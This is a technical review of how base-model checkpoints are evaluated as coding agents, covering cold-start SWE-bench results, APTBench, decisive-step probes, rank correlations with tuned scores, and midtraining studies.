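When the bridge can't parse an output, it still has to return something to the agent. If it returned a reply with no action, the agent would treat the model as finished and exit normally. The harness would then collect whatever patch existed, and the tests would reject it. The log would show an ordinary failed attempt, although the model had never sent a command the agent could run.

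The bridge raises an error instead, which keeps the two kinds of failure separate. Suppose a checkpoint makes 100 runs, of which 60 end in a formatting failure and 10 solve the task. It solves 10% of all runs but 25% of the runs that stayed readable. The 10% figure measures the checkpoint and the interface together. The checkpoint's skill at repair is closer to 25%, though that figure is probably too high because shorter and easier tasks offer fewer chances to make a formatting error. Nobody can calculate it if the log puts all 90 unsuccessful runs in one category.

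When Yu and colleagues overloaded a shared model server, unmarked failures made their scores misleading. After too many rejected requests, the server returned nothing, and the run ended with only the changes made before the base model took over. The scoring program treated these runs as failed attempts by the model. One candidate scored zero while the server was overloaded and 34.7% when rerun under normal conditions. The team now keeps the load below the server's limit and deletes empty results from any period when the server was failing.

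The bridge deliberately sends a reply with no action in one test, which starts from another model's run and gives the base model three steps. After the third step, the empty reply makes the agent exit cleanly so that the harness can still score the patch. Without it, the run would continue until it timed out and there would be no patch to score.

### Six base models from a cold start

The table sets each checkpoint's cold-start score beside the reported score of its post-trained release. Nemotron is NVIDIA's own family of models.

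| Model | Post-trained release, pass@1 | Base checkpoint from a cold start, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.0% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 70.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 69.2% | 20.2% |
| Nemotron-Super | 60.5% | 0% |
| Nemotron-Nano | 38.8% | 0% |

The zeros are unlikely to be bad luck. If a checkpoint attempted each of the 500 tasks once and solved none, its true solve rate is probably below 0.6%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With one attempt per task, Qwen's 20.2% would be exactly 101 solved tasks.

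Size can't explain the pattern, since Nemotron-Ultra has 550 billion parameters and solved nothing, while Qwen's model did better with 35 billion. The quality of the tuned versions doesn't explain it either, because Qwen's release ranks only fourth of the six. Yu and colleagues' explanation is familiarity with agent-style text, and the fact that Qwen trained its chat-turn tokens lends this a little support. But the bridge's transcript contains no such tokens, so if the cold start used that transcript, the advantage must have come from the kind of text Qwen saw in training and not from the tokens themselves.

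The five checkpoints that scored zero could all produce commands that the agent accepted and that fixed real bugs when given part of another model's successful run. Yu and colleagues started them just before the successful edit in that run, and they solved between 18% (Nemotron-Nano) and 68% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of 98 SWE-bench Verified tasks in at least one of eight tries.

This rules out the most pessimistic explanation for the zeros but doesn't establish their cause. Another model's run gives the checkpoint many examples of well-formed calls and shows where the bug is. A cold start provides neither, so the checkpoints might have failed because they lacked examples to copy or because they couldn't carry out the investigation themselves.

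### What is missing from the cold-start report

Yu and colleagues devote only a short appendix to the cold-start test. They give a temperature of 0.6 for base checkpoints that operate a harness, but for this test they don't name the agent, the step limit, the output limit or the number of runs per task. They also don't state whether the bridge used its steer and prefill, and they give no parse rates or breakdown of how the unsuccessful runs ended.

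Some of these details could produce a zero by themselves. If the steer was present from the first step, it directed the checkpoints to edit code they had not yet seen. If the three-step limit also applied, they had almost no time to find the bug. Qwen's 20.2% makes it doubtful that the limit applied, but the appendix is too short to rule it out.

How parse failures are handled may matter most. If the first invalid output ends a run and a repair takes ten steps, the share of runs that finish at a parse rate of $q$ is $q^{10}$, assuming independent errors. Out of 500 runs, an average of about 54 would finish at a parse rate of 80%, and half a run at 50%. Even a checkpoint that could repair every bug in the benchmark would probably score zero if half its outputs failed to parse, as in the prefilling test.

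An invalid output does less harm if the agent can recover from it. Gulati explains in *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025) that Mini-SWE-agent adds an error message to the conversation and continues the run. The same checkpoint would lose about half its steps but could still finish many tasks if the step limit was generous and the error messages didn't cause more mistakes.

Some indirect evidence suggests that format was a problem at the start of runs. In a separate analysis, Yu and colleagues measured how well base models predicted the text of tool calls. They suspect that the models had trouble with the formatting at early steps because the context contained few earlier calls to copy. That explanation would also apply to a cold start, which begins with no earlier calls.

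JSON is a less likely cause. The agent used for SWE-bench Verified took fenced blocks, at least in the test that started from another model's run. If the cold start used the same agent, the checkpoints did not have to handle JSON's nested escaping.

### The zeros beside ASAP's scores

The five zeros from one laboratory and the six non-zero scores from another are less contradictory than they look, because Qin and colleagues removed the prefix for only two of their models, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the only model that both groups ran from a cold start.

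| | Yu and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cold-start score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2% | 24.0% |
| Other models from a cold start | Five, all 0% | MiMo-V2.5, 28.0% |
| Tasks | SWE-bench Verified | 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified |
| Runs per task | Not given | 3 |
| Temperature | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Step limit | Not given | 30 |
| Output limit per step | Not given | 2,048 tokens |

The two studies agree well on the shared model. Their results differ by 3.8 points, and the ASAP figure alone has a standard error of about four points. This agreement is somewhat surprising given ASAP's format and hints, but these may help Qwen less than other models if its training already covered how agent runs usually go.

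Neither study shows how the other's method would have performed on the remaining models. With ASAP, DeepSeek-V4-Pro might solve a fifth of the tasks or none. MiMo-V2.5 might score zero in Yu and colleagues' setup. The two models that succeeded from a cold start were also the top two of the six in ASAP's main test, so they are a poor guide to base models in general.

### How to find the cause of the zeros

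Yu and colleagues could check this most easily by reporting how many of the unsuccessful runs ended in an unreadable output, a server error, an empty patch or a wrong patch. This would need no new runs if they kept their logs. If nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs broke off at an unreadable output, its score of zero would measure the interface.

A new experiment would run all six checkpoints on the same 100 tasks that Qin and colleagues used, first in ASAP's format without a prefix and then through the bridge with every setting recorded. A hundred tasks are enough to detect a substantial effect, since a checkpoint that solves 3% of tasks would score zero on a random sample of that size only about 5% of the time. If the five checkpoints that originally scored zero solved tasks in ASAP's format, this would indicate that the original interface caused at least some of those zeros.

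If the checkpoints still solved nothing, a third condition could add a mask that makes every call valid. A checkpoint that still scored zero would be failing for lack of persistence or skill, and its patches would help show which. A fourth condition could start the run with a few uninformative commands, as in the control for ASAP's prefix. If those commands raised the scores, the checkpoints had lacked examples of the format rather than knowledge of where the bug was.

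Another useful test would be to run a tuned release, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, through the same text interface as its base model. A score near its usual 80% would show that an agent can work well through the bridge. A low score would be harder to interpret, because tuned models can fail with a prefilled call for reasons that don't affect base models.

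## APTBench and decisive-step probes: testing without a full agent run

When a base model scores zero on a full agent run, the harness can be as much the cause as the model. Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by taking another agent's successful run, cutting it off partway, and measuring how well the base model predicts, recognizes or supplies the next step. The base model then doesn't have to complete a whole task, and most of these tests need no harness.

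### Multiple-choice questions from finished runs

*APTBench*, published in October 2025, contains 3,727 questions about software engineering and 2,255 about web research. The software questions test three kinds of ability.

| Ability | What the model has to do | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose a setup plan for a repository, or the next step of a repair run | Multiple choice |
| Action | Write the next command | Completion, exact match |
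| Task-specific skills | Find the faulty code, choose the patch that fixes it, choose a test that reproduces the bug, or handle a setup error | Multiple choice |

In one planning question, the model reads part of a repair run and chooses the next step from options such as these:

- run the script that reproduces the bug again, to check the fix;
- correct the return values of the `estimate_type` method;
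- look for other tests that the change might affect.

The correct option in the answer key is to run the script, because the recorded agent did that next. The wrong options come from later steps of the same run. An engineer could reasonably look for affected tests before rerunning the script, so the "correct" answer here is little more than the one that matches the recording.

The prompt starts with three solved questions in the same layout. After the new question, it ends with

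```
The correct next step plan is (
```

so that the likeliest next token is an answer letter. The open bracket works like the prefilled start of a tool call in NVIDIA's bridge.

Completion questions can be even more arbitrary. One of them describes the setup of a research repository and lists the commands so far, ending with `pip install omegaconf` and `pip install PyYAML`. The only accepted answer is `pip install requests`. The plan in the prompt includes installing the required dependencies but doesn't name them, so a model that hasn't memorized this repository has to guess the next package. The best of 14 base models matched the exact command in 43.2% of such setup questions.

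Static questions don't remove every format problem either. GLM-4.5 scored 0% at writing the next command in repair runs, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27.0%. Yet GLM-4.5's base model solved 16.0% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with ASAP and SWE-agent, so it can write commands. The prompts for this part are 32,000 to 128,000 tokens long even without the solved examples, and *APTBench* attributes some low scores to poor handling of long inputs.

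The argument for APTBench is that it tracks later agent scores better than general tests do. Six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although their tuned versions differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. *APTBench* reports that its own averages correlate much more strongly with agent scores, and more strongly still when the longest questions are left out.

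### The decisive step

Yu and colleagues looked for a point in each run where the task's tests, rather than the recording, determine which action is right. They call it the *decisive step*, the first step after which the tests pass. Let $C$ be the set of steps that change code, $P_{\le T}$ the combined patch after step $T$, and $V(P)=1$ if patch $P$ passes the tests. Then

$$T^*=\min\{T\in C:\ V(P_{\le T})=1\}.$$

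Suppose, for example, that an agent is working on the 29 February bug, and the tests require the function to accept 29 February 2024 and reject 29 February 2023.

| Step | What the agent does | Tests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens `dates.py` | No code change, so no test |
| 2 | Writes a script that reproduces the crash | Fail |
| 3 | Raises the highest permitted day in February from 28 to 29 | Fail, because the function now accepts 29 February 2023 |
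| 4 | Adds a leap-year check | Pass |
| 5 | Deletes the script | Pass |

Here $C=\{2,3,4,5\}$ and $T^*=4$. The base model sees the task and steps 1 to 3, and the probe concerns the leap-year check.

To find $T^*$, a program replays the run in a fresh container and tests the patch. To save time, it uses bisection, testing the final patch, then one from the middle of the run, and repeatedly halving the interval in which the result changes. This assumes the tests keep passing once they have passed. If an agent fixed a bug, broke the fix and then repaired it, bisection could identify the later repair.

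The decisive step has a verified right answer, but it may contain little of the work. If the agent had written the whole leap-year check in step 3 but left out a colon, step 4 would only add the colon, and a base model could succeed by proofreading. Yu and colleagues took their runs from GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, so the text before the decisive step also comes from much stronger agents.

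### How probable the successful action is

The cheapest probe measures how much probability the base model gives to the action that made the tests pass. It uses bits per byte (BPB):

$$\text{BPB}(\theta)=\frac{-\sum_{j\in S}\log_2 p_\theta(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1})}{|B|}$$

Here $t_1,t_2,\dots$ are the tokens of the run so far followed by the action, $S$ selects the action tokens that count toward the score, and $|B|$ is their total length in bytes. A lower value means the model assigns the action a higher probability. Dividing by bytes makes the values comparable between models with different tokenizers.

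A small difference in BPB becomes a large difference in probability over a whole action. On runs from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer repair tasks, Nemotron-Nano's base checkpoint had a BPB of 0.149 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's had 0.092. At those averages, a 200-byte action takes 29.8 bits and 18.4 bits respectively, so the Qwen checkpoint would assign the complete action about 2,700 ($2^{11.4}$) times the probability that the Nemotron checkpoint would.

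The score leaves out, or *masks*, the formatting around a tool call. In the call

```
{"type": "function", "function": {"name": "bash", "arguments": "..."}}
```

only the tool's name, `bash`, and the contents of the arguments count, along with any reasoning in ordinary language. The model still sees the rest as context. Without the mask, a model could get a poor score because the call's notation surprised it, even if it found the repair itself quite predictable. Masking improved the match with later agent scores on all three sets of runs, most of all on SWE-bench Verified, where the decisive step often comes before the model has seen many calls.

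### Choosing a patch and taking over the run

BPB can't show whether a model can distinguish a working fix from a broken one, since the two may differ by a single character. Yu and colleagues therefore built a multiple-choice test, Patch MCQ. They had other tuned models propose actions at the decisive step, ran the tests on each, and kept the ones that failed as wrong answers. They then give the base model the run so far and four options, of which only the original action passes the tests.

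Some models favor a particular answer letter regardless of the option it labels, so each question appears with its options in four rotated orders, and the score averages each option's probability over the four orders. The ten base models could use up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, and they scored between 28.7% and 50.8% on 756 questions from DeepSWE runs, where chance is 25%.

The style of the options may reveal which one is right. The right answers come from GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and the named sources of wrong answers are all other models, such as Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A base model that recognized the difference in style could do better than chance without understanding the bug. The researchers balanced the lengths of the options, so picking the longest one doesn't help.

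The remaining probe, prefix-conditioned pass@K, is the takeover test NVIDIA built its bridge for. The base model starts just before the decisive step, and any working fix counts, even if it differs completely from the original. With 32 attempts at each of 120 DeepSWE tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base checkpoint solved 45.8% of the tasks and Nemotron-Nano's solved 2.5% (three tasks).

More attempts don't always improve the ranking. On prefixes from SWE-bench Verified, the rank correlation with later scores was 0.988 with 8 or 16 attempts but fell to 0.906 with 32, because the strongest models had too few failures left to separate them. Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, tied at 83.7%.

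### Rank correlations over ten models

Yu and colleagues ran all three probes on ten base checkpoints and compared the results with the tuned releases' SWE-bench Verified scores. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The probes in this table come from DeepSWE runs, so the correlation doesn't depend on reusing the same tasks.

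| Test of the base checkpoint | Rank correlation with tuned SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|
| BPB of the successful action | 0.964 |
| Prefix-conditioned pass@32 | 0.951 |
| *APTBench*, web research average | 0.903 |
| *APTBench*, software average | 0.879 |
| Patch MCQ, with reasoning | 0.867 |
| RepoBench (completing code with context from other files) | 0.830 |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 0.758 |
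| MBPP (writing short programs) | 0.091 |
| HumanEval (writing single functions) | −0.394 |

Models now do well on tests like HumanEval, so their scores are close together and minor differences decide the order. On MBPP, a similar test, the ten checkpoints all scored between 67.2% and 86.0%, while the tuned agents ranged from 38.8% to 80.6%. The negative value for HumanEval therefore probably doesn't mean that skill at writing functions makes a worse agent.

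The correlations are also uncertain because they come from only ten models. An approximate 95% interval (using Fisher's transformation) runs from 0.85 to 0.99 for BPB and from 0.42 to 0.96 for RepoBench. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the checkpoints aren't independent. Three are Nemotron models and two are DeepSeek-V4 models, and models in the same family presumably share much of their training data and methods. The evidence that BPB beats HumanEval is strong, but its lead over RepoBench or APTBench could change with a different set of models.

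The same caution applies to the choice of the decisive step. Scoring every step of a run gave a rank correlation of 0.915, and scoring only the decisive one raised it to 0.964. Without ties, Spearman's formula for ten models is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{990},$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. The sum of squares fell from 14 to 6, which a change in the position of a few models can produce. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which uses the scores themselves, barely moved, from 0.960 to 0.965. Most of the predictive power was therefore already there in the likelihood of the whole run.

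Another result casts doubt on whether BPB measures skill at repair. Yu and colleagues scored each Patch MCQ option separately and took the one with the lowest BPB as the model's choice. The ten models averaged 26.9% on DeepSWE questions, barely above chance, and 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified questions. Base models assign about the same probability to a competent agent's broken patch as to a working one. The high correlation more likely comes from how well a checkpoint predicts competent agents' code in general. That makes BPB useful for choosing a checkpoint, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint can identify which fix works.

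### Invalid questions that still rank models

Yu and colleagues also audited 1,682 of the software questions in *APTBench*, from four of its eight software parts. They wrote a rubric with help from an AI agent and applied it by automated review, which ran code where necessary. The review marked 727 questions (43.2%) as invalid because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. In one question, two options had identical text but only one counted as correct. In another, a user had asked how a dataset was processed, and the official answer was to reinstall a software package.

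| Part | Questions | Judged invalid | Rank correlation with tuned SWE-bench Verified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the patch | 232 | 27.2% | 0.830 |
| Choose the next step | 243 | 33.3% | 0.806 |
| Choose the test | 1,060 | 42.5% | 0.316 |
| Handle a setup error | 147 | 90.5% | 0.770 |

Nearly all the questions in the part about setup errors failed the audit, yet that part ranked the models almost as well as the better parts did. Kimi K2's base model matched the answer key on 126 of its 147 questions (85.7%). Only 14 of the 147 passed the audit, so the model must have matched the key on at least 112 questions that failed.

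A plausible explanation is how *APTBench* made the wrong options. A language model took the official answer and removed steps, added harmful ones or changed their order. A base model can often spot the one plan that is still coherent, whether or not that plan would solve the user's problem. The audit may also have been too strict. It was automated, and NVIDIA's researchers had a competing test to promote, though examples like the duplicated option are hard to defend.

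A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a test measures the skill its questions are meant to test. Models with more and better pretraining tend to do better at nearly everything, so a test that measures overall quality will rank them well for almost any purpose. The web research questions, which the audit didn't cover, predicted software repair scores slightly better than the software questions did. This may not matter to a laboratory that only wants to pick the best of several checkpoints, but it does if the laboratory treats the score as a measure of a particular skill. It also matters if the laboratory chooses training data to raise the score, because a checkpoint could then get better at spotting intact plans without becoming a better agent.

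This objection also applies to NVIDIA's probes, because the evidence for them is a correlation across models that differ in size, data and developer. A fairer test is to tune several checkpoints in the same way. Yu and colleagues did this with three checkpoints, giving each 1,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

| Base checkpoint | BPB | SWE-bench Verified after identical tuning | SWE-bench Verified, public release |
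|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano | 0.149 | 28.5% | 38.8% |
| Nemotron-Super | 0.100 | 53.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.092 | 61.2% | 69.2% |

All three probes ranked the checkpoints correctly when they used SWE-bench Pro runs, as in this table, but a random ordering of three checkpoints would be right one time in six. With DeepSWE runs, BPB and Patch MCQ each ranked one pair in the wrong order. The experiment has the right design but is far too small to show whether the probes rank checkpoints reliably.

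### Rubrics and cheap benchmark questions

Other researchers have tried to predict post-training results in areas other than agentic coding. In *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had base models choose between an answer that met every item on a checklist and one that failed some. Their method, RuDE, covers medical advice, legal and financial questions, complex instructions and creative writing. They report correlations above 0.90 between the base models' results and the scores of their tuned versions.

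Li and colleagues also trained three Qwen base models by reinforcement learning on medical questions. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model finished ahead of the older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, as RuDE had predicted, which shows that the method doesn't just reward size. But some RuDE scores are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 41.4% on questions with two options in random order. A model that couldn't tell good answers from bad would score near 50%, so many of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs were probably unreadable and counted as wrong. If so, RuDE partly measures whether a base model can follow the question format.

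In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predict a model's agent score directly from its answers to 100 questions. Their program selects the questions from 19 inexpensive benchmarks and fits a regression from the answers to the score. To test it, they left out one of 14 models at a time and predicted its score using the other 13. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified were off by an average of only 2.1 percentage points, but their rank correlation with the actual scores was 0.67.

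These two figures show that ranking models and predicting their scores are different problems. If the models' true scores are close together, predictions can all be within two points and still put many models in the wrong order. A test can also rank models perfectly without predicting their scores.

PACE has not solved the problem for base models, because all 14 models in the study were tuned. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow for a model unlike those used to fit the regression, and an untuned checkpoint is very unlike them. It is also hard to tell from the selected questions why a model succeeds. They report that 65 of the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified test visual understanding, although that benchmark's tasks contain only text. The program chose those questions because they separated these particular models.

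### Why a ranking can't settle a safety threshold

A developer choosing between checkpoints needs to know which will make the better agent. A safety team usually needs to know whether the tuned model will be able to do some dangerous task often enough to require extra safeguards, and it may have to decide this before post-training. That depends on the model's absolute level of ability, which Spearman's correlation doesn't measure. The correlation would stay the same if every tuned model's score were halved.

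Fitting a line to the ten models does give an absolute forecast, but not a precise one. With a Pearson correlation of 0.965 between BPB and the tuned scores $d_i$, the typical error around the line is

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{(1-r^2)\sum_i(d_i-\bar d)^2}{n-2}}=\sqrt{\frac{(1-0.965^2)\times 1623}{8}}\approx 3.7\text{ points}.$$

For a new model near the middle of the range, the 95% prediction interval is about 9 points either way, or about 14 points for Patch MCQ and pass@32. Even with the narrower interval, a team with a forecast of 50% can expect a result anywhere from 41% to 59%, which doesn't help much if the threshold is 50%.

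The interval is also valid only if the new model resembles the other ten and its developer tunes it about as well as theirs did. The comparison with identical tuning shows how much tuning can matter, since the same Nemotron-Super base weights led to 53.1% in one case and 60.5% in the other. If the threshold were 55%, one result would be below it and the other above, even though any probe of the base checkpoint gives the same reading for both. Some of the gap may come from differences in the harness, but a safety team has to allow for those too, because users can choose their own harness.

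Moving to a different type of task adds more uncertainty. Kimi K2's tuned version ranks fourth of the ten on SWE-bench Verified but eighth on Terminal-Bench 2.1. BPB's rank correlation drops from 0.964 to 0.833 when the target is Terminal-Bench. Gemma 4 26B scores 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has the same kind of task in nine programming languages. Cyberattacks would differ even more from the tasks behind these correlations. To set a threshold for them, a team would need base and tuned scores on cyberattack tasks from enough earlier models to estimate the error, including some whose developers had tried hard to bring out that ability.

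## One training run tested at nine checkpoints

Checkpoints from a single training run share an architecture and their earlier data, so differences between them are easier to explain than differences between models from separate developers. Qin and colleagues tested nine checkpoints of an unreleased base model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active per token. Each checkpoint attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks eight times with ASAP and SWE-agent, and all nine started from the same three-step prefixes.

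The model's training had five stages.

| Stage | Training data | Context length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General pretraining data | 8K tokens |
| 2 | A higher-quality mixture with question answering and instruction following, at a falling learning rate | 8K |
| 3 | Agent trajectories for the first time | 32K |
| 4 | Agent trajectories continue | 128K |
| 5 | Agent trajectories continue | 256K |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. For each of stages 1 to 4, the researchers tested one checkpoint after two thirds of the stage's tokens and another at the end.

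The model solved 10.15% of the tasks at the end of stage 2 and 22.95% two thirds of the way through stage 3. It reached 27.30% at the end of stage 3, 29.95% after stage 4 and 30.65% after stage 5. It therefore gained more than half of its final score during stage 3.

### Readable commands came before repairs

The model learned to write readable commands earlier, in stage 2. From the end of stage 1 to the end of stage 2, valid tool calls rose from 79.78% to 97.06%, and the share of turns that the harness could parse rose from 88.81% to 99.41%. The training data still contained no agent trajectories. Qin and colleagues credit the question-and-answer and instruction data, although the cleaner mixture and the falling learning rate may also have helped.

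These gains led to few repairs, and only 36.33% of runs ended with an applicable patch. The model opened relevant files more often, but its editing and testing improved slowly.

Formatting had little room to improve in stage 3, because with 97% of calls valid, a 30-step run loses only about one step. But the share of runs with an applicable patch rose to 63.88%. The model tested its work in 65.64% of runs, edited source files on its own in 42.86%, and got stuck repeating commands less often.

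The gap between 63.88% and 42.86% means that at least a fifth of the runs had an applicable patch without an edit that counted as the model's own change to the source. Some of those patches may have contained only new files, such as test scripts. An applicable patch is therefore a loose sign of progress, and it helps to split the score in two:

$$\text{tasks solved}=\text{runs with an applicable patch}\times\text{share of those patches that pass}.$$

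The second factor, patch accuracy, rose from 27.9% at the end of stage 2 to 42.7% at the end of stage 3. If the model had produced more patches at the old accuracy, its score would have risen to only 17.8%. If its patches had become more accurate but no more numerous, the score would have been 15.5%. The score reached 27.30% because the model became better both at completing repairs and at getting them right.

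This order might have been different without the prefix, because a stage 2 checkpoint given only the task statement might still have struggled with the format.

### Changes within a stage

Comparing two checkpoints from the same stage keeps the data and context length the same. Qin and colleagues compared ASAP's score with an average of conventional benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, including MMLU, GSM8K and RepoBench. The table gives the change over the last third of each stage's tokens, in percentage points for ASAP and benchmark points for the average.

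| Stage | ASAP, pass@1 | Conventional average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.23 | +0.25 |
| 2 | +0.73 | +2.31 |
| 3 | +4.35 | +0.09 |
| 4 | +1.10 | −0.13 |

They conclude that ASAP is much more sensitive to continued gains in agent ability. Some of its changes are small enough to be noise, though. If these checkpoints vary as much from run to run as the tuned models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the difference between two eight-run averages has a standard deviation of

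$$1.5\times\sqrt{\tfrac18+\tfrac18}=0.75\text{ points}.$$

The gains in stages 1 and 3 are well outside that range, but the gains in stages 2 and 4 and the 0.70-point rise from the end of stage 4 to the end of stage 5 are not.

A point of ASAP score also isn't equivalent to a point on the conventional average. An average over many benchmarks may be much less noisy, so its rise of 0.25 could be as reliable as ASAP's rise of 2.23. A fair test of sensitivity would divide each measure's change by the noise in that measure.

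In stage 2, the conventional average changed more than ASAP did. That stage's data included questions and answers, the format of many conventional benchmarks. ASAP changed more in stage 3, after the developers added agent trajectories. Each measure seems to change most when the training data starts to resemble its test.

Stage 1 doesn't fit this pattern. It included no agent trajectories and didn't change the context length, but the model's agent score still rose by 2.23 points. Ordinary pretraining can therefore make a model a somewhat better agent. Since the behavioral measures compare only the ends of stages, it's unclear whether this gain came from more readable commands or better repairs.

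### New data or longer context in stage 3

The large rise in stage 3 could come from the agent trajectories, the 32K context, or both, because that stage introduced them together. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this. They used YaRN, which extends a model's context window, to run the stage 2 checkpoint beyond its 8K training length, but an extended window may not work as well as a trained one.

Agent runs quickly exceed 8K tokens. At roughly four characters per token, a single observation at ASAP's length limit is about 25,000 tokens. The stage 2 checkpoint may have lost track of its work simply because it had never trained on text that long.

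The later stages don't separate the effects of context length and agent data. Moving from 32K to 256K added only 3.35 points, and the model also trained on more agent data during those stages. The small gain is therefore as much evidence against the importance of data as against the importance of context length.

*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* provides better evidence. In it, an NVIDIA team varied the data while keeping the context length fixed. The team started from a Nemotron 3.5 Lightning checkpoint trained at 8K and gave it 100 billion tokens of *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and post-training. One version trained at 256K on software data such as repositories and pull requests (proposed code changes with their discussion). The other added a small share of agent trajectories. Both versions and the original checkpoint then received the same 100 billion tokens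 of supervised fine-tuning.

| Training before fine-tuning | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands | Average over five other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| No midtraining | 59.7% | 45.8% |
| Midtraining without agent trajectories | 60.5% | 47.8% |
| Midtraining with agent trajectories | 63.5% | 59.0% |

Longer context and ordinary software data together added 0.8 points in OpenHands and about 2 points elsewhere. The agent trajectories added a further 3.0 and 11.2 points, respectively, so they are more likely to be the main cause of the rise in Qin and colleagues' stage 3.

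However, all of NVIDIA's scores come after fine-tuning, which can hide the effect of a difference in context length. The team also fine-tuned a Lightning checkpoint taken after long-context training. It scored 60.7%, against 59.7% for the 8K checkpoint, a difference within the variation between runs. Fine-tuning had apparently removed most of the disadvantage of starting at 8K. Context length could matter more in ASAP's test, because an untuned 8K checkpoint would still have that disadvantage. The NVIDIA team also made only one training run per version.

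*daVinci-Dev* (2026) provides evidence from models that were not fine-tuned. It describes midtraining two Qwen2.5 base models on pull requests, agent trajectories or both, and reports that the models could work as agents straight after midtraining only when the mixture included trajectories. It gives no score for an untuned model midtrained only on pull requests, so the size of the effect is unknown. Length is a confound here as well, because the researchers discarded pull requests above 32K tokens but kept trajectories of up to 128K.

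Qin and colleagues could separate the two causes by training two copies of the stage 2 checkpoint at 32K, one with trajectories and one with other long documents. Their existing logs might also help. If the stage 2 checkpoint worked well until its context passed 8K tokens, context length would be the likelier cause. If it already failed to make edits in shorter contexts, the missing agent data would be the better explanation.

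### Further training and missed ability

The rise from 10.15% to 27.30% might seem to show that the stage 2 test missed 17 points of ability. It doesn't, because the weights changed in between. Let $B_m(t)$ be the score of checkpoint $t$ when researchers run it with method $m$. Then

$$\underbrace{B_{m'}(t)-B_m(t)}_{\text{better method, same weights}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\underbrace{B_m(t')-B_m(t)}_{\text{same method, further training}}$$

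are different quantities. ASAP's comparison of JSON with other formats measured the first, which reveals ability already in the weights. The nine-checkpoint study measured the second.

A fixed method may still draw out more of one checkpoint's ability than another's. ASAP's log looks like an agent trajectory, so a model probably handles it better after training on trajectories. Suppose the stage 2 checkpoint had the skill to fix 20% of the bugs but lost track of the task in half of those runs. Training that only made the log familiar could then double its score from 10% to 20% without improving its understanding of code.

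Some evidence suggests that stage 3 also gave the model new ability. The stage 3 patches were more accurate, which familiarity with the log would not obviously explain. Qin and colleagues also found similar improvements at higher values of $k$. If stage 3 had only made occasional successes more reliable, pass@8 should have gained much less than pass@1. Neither result rules out the possibility that earlier tests missed ability the model already had, because a model that handles long runs better might also gather better evidence before writing its patch.

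Fine-tuning the stage 2 and stage 3 checkpoints on the same small set of examples would be a useful test. If this closed most of the gap between them, the stage 2 checkpoint probably had much of the ability already. If the gap remained, stage 3 probably taught something that brief fine-tuning can't. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned four open models this way, but not their internal checkpoints.

### What the name "base model" leaves out

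In this training run, "base model" can mean a stage 2 checkpoint trained on no agent trajectories or a stage 5 checkpoint trained on them for three stages. Published training recipes vary just as widely.

| Work | Starting model | Agent data added before fine-tuning | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|
| *daVinci-Dev* | Qwen2.5-32B and 72B | About 74,000 recorded runs, 3.1 billion tokens | Runs of up to 128K |
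| *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Super | Over a million recorded runs, about 39 billion tokens | 256K |
| AgentFounder | Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 300 billion tokens of agent and reasoning data, much of it synthetic | 32K, then 128K |

The last row comes from *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). To avoid paying for millions of web searches, the developers produced much of their data without real runs. They had a language model write a plan and a first tool call for each synthetic question, but didn't execute the call. A model can learn from this data how agents plan and phrase their commands, but not how a real tool responds. The developers again changed the context length and the data together, extending the context to 128K for a second stage of higher-quality agent data.

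A modest amount of data from recorded runs can have a large effect. daVinci-Dev used runs in which GLM-4.6, a tuned model, worked through software tasks in SWE-agent. Counting repeats of the successful runs, the data came to about 4.5 billion tokens. After training on these alone, with no fine-tuning, the 32B model solved 43.7% of SWE-bench Verified and the 72B model 47.1%. Adding 41.9 billion tokens of Python pull requests raised the scores to 49.9% and 54.8%. The researchers infer that the runs teach a model how to interact with its environment, while the pull requests supply knowledge of code. The larger mixture also involved far more training, which could account for part of the gain.

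Both models had already trained on the harness used to test them, so their scores are little guide to how Qwen2.5's original base models would have done without that training. Fine-tuning the original 72B model on only the successful runs gave 56.6%, less than two points above the version that had only midtraining. A laboratory can put much the same data into midtraining or fine-tuning, so a checkpoint can be nearly as good an agent as a fine-tuned model and still count as a base model.

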